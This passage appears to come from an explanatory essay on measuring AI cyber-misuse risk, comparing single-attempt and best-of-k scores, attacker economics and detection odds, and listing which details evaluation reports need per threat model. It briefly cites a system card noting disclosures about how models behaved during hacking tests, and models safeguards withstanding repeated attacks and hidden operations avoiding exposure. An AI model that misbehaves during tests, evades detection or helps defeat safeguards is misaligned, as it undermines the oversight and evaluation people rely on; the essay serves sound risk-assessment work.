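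2. Choose tasks that stand in for the necessary skills.
3. Decide how to test the model on them, alone or with a person.
4. Show that the model doesn't let the attacker perform as well as someone from a more skilled group.

The reasoning is that a model unable to help with the easiest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. The template also has a place for "defeaters", reasons the evidence might not support the claim.

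Repeated attempts can be such a defeater. Suppose a trained apprentice solves 30% of the tasks, and a system has a 2% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. On single attempts, the system does far worse than the apprentice. With 50 tries per task it solves 64%, so the claim fails if the attacker can make 50 tries and recognise a success. A developer who names the attacker in the first step has to decide which comparison is fair.

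Goemans and colleagues note that a developer can't effectively withdraw an open model after release, so the argument for releasing it needs more foresight. The developer also can't limit how often people run the model, which makes it hard to justify assessing risk with a small number of attempts (k).

Once a model is capable of harm, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability. The developer has to argue instead that safeguards prevent misuse, or that the model behaves well even when it could do harm. OpenAI makes this kind of argument for releasing Astra. The best-of-k score on hacking tests then matters less than how well the safeguards withstand repeated attacks.

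### What attackers really do

None of these scores shows whether criminals want the capability. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) point out in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate its frequency and consequences. A benchmark helps identify the hazard but provides only part of what is needed to estimate its frequency. Attackers are also more likely to use AI if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more victims, requires little skill and helps them avoid defences.

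Phishing, in which fraudsters send deceptive messages to steal money or information, is their main example. Language models could write convincing messages by 2023, but the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing that year. An industry group recorded a sudden drop, which it linked to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses, so fraudsters were probably not limited by their ability to write the messages.

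Researchers may have measured the wrong skill by testing whether models can write convincing emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers deliberately write implausible messages so that only the most gullible people reply. A model could score 100% for convincing emails and still be useless to such a scammer.

This is a good reason to distrust a benchmark score on its own, but not to wait for attacks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt AI, and their evidence predates today's agents. Like a run of failed attempts, a lack of incidents means little unless we know how many people tried.

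Incidents already affect developers' risk judgments. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during hacking tests. It made this change even though the few real cases could not provide a reliable rate.

### One system and three attackers

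Suppose an AI system succeeds on 2% of its attempts and each run costs $10. Whether that is dangerous depends on who uses it.

If each attempt costs $10 and succeeds 2% of the time, a criminal who will accept any victim pays an average of $500 per success. A budget of $10,000 buys 1,000 attempts and about 20 successes. If each success brings in $800, the criminal makes a profit of about $6,000. If each brings in $400, the criminal loses about $2,000. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is almost 100% in both cases, so we can't use it to tell whether the crime is profitable.

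A spy needs access to one guarded company, which notices 10% of failed attempts and shuts the spy out for good the first time it notices one. The detection formula gives a 17% chance of success. The spy makes about 8.5 attempts on average and spends $85, so a bigger budget wouldn't help. If the company notices half of all failures, the chance drops to 3.9%. An evaluator who knows nothing about the company's monitoring can say only that the chance is between 2% and almost 100%.

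A third attacker searches one program for flaws on a private copy, where a test confirms any success. If every attempt has an independent 2% chance, 149 runs cost $1,490 and give a 95% chance of at least one success. But the 2% may be an average over many programs. If the system has a 10% chance per attempt on one program in five and no chance on the others, 149 runs give only a 20% chance of success on a randomly chosen program. If it always succeeds on one program in fifty and never on the rest, the chance is 2%.

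A newer system with twice the success rate changes the three cases by different amounts. The last row assumes equal odds on every program.

| Threat model | Relevant number | 2% per attempt | 4% per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate crime | Expected cost per success | $500 | $250 |
| One guarded target, 10% of failures noticed | Chance of success before detection | 17% | 29% |
| Private search of one program | Cost of a 95% chance of success | $1,490 | $740 |

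Nobody could work out all three numbers from a report that gave only the 2%. The details a report must include depend on the threat model.

| Threat model | Measure | Details the report must state |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate crime | Expected cost per success | Cost of successful and failed runs, token counts, human labour |
| One guarded target | Chance of success before detection | Single-attempt success rate, presence of defenders, share of failures they notice and stop |
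| Private search for flaws | Best-of-k success | Runs and successes for each task, limit on each run, verifier |
| Attack in many steps | Success rate at each step | Where each run stopped, what progress it kept, any human help |
| Long hidden operation | All-k success | Number of actions, chance of exposure per action |
| Beginner seeking biological help | Success within a few trials, using checks available to a beginner | Answers per question, method of choosing between them, treatment of refusals |
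| Repeated attacks on safeguards | Chance of resisting all k attempts | Attempts and results for each scenario, whether the attacker adapted |
| Rare harmful act in ordinary use | Chance of at least one case across all runs | Number of test runs, harmful cases found, similarity to real use, expected number of runs |
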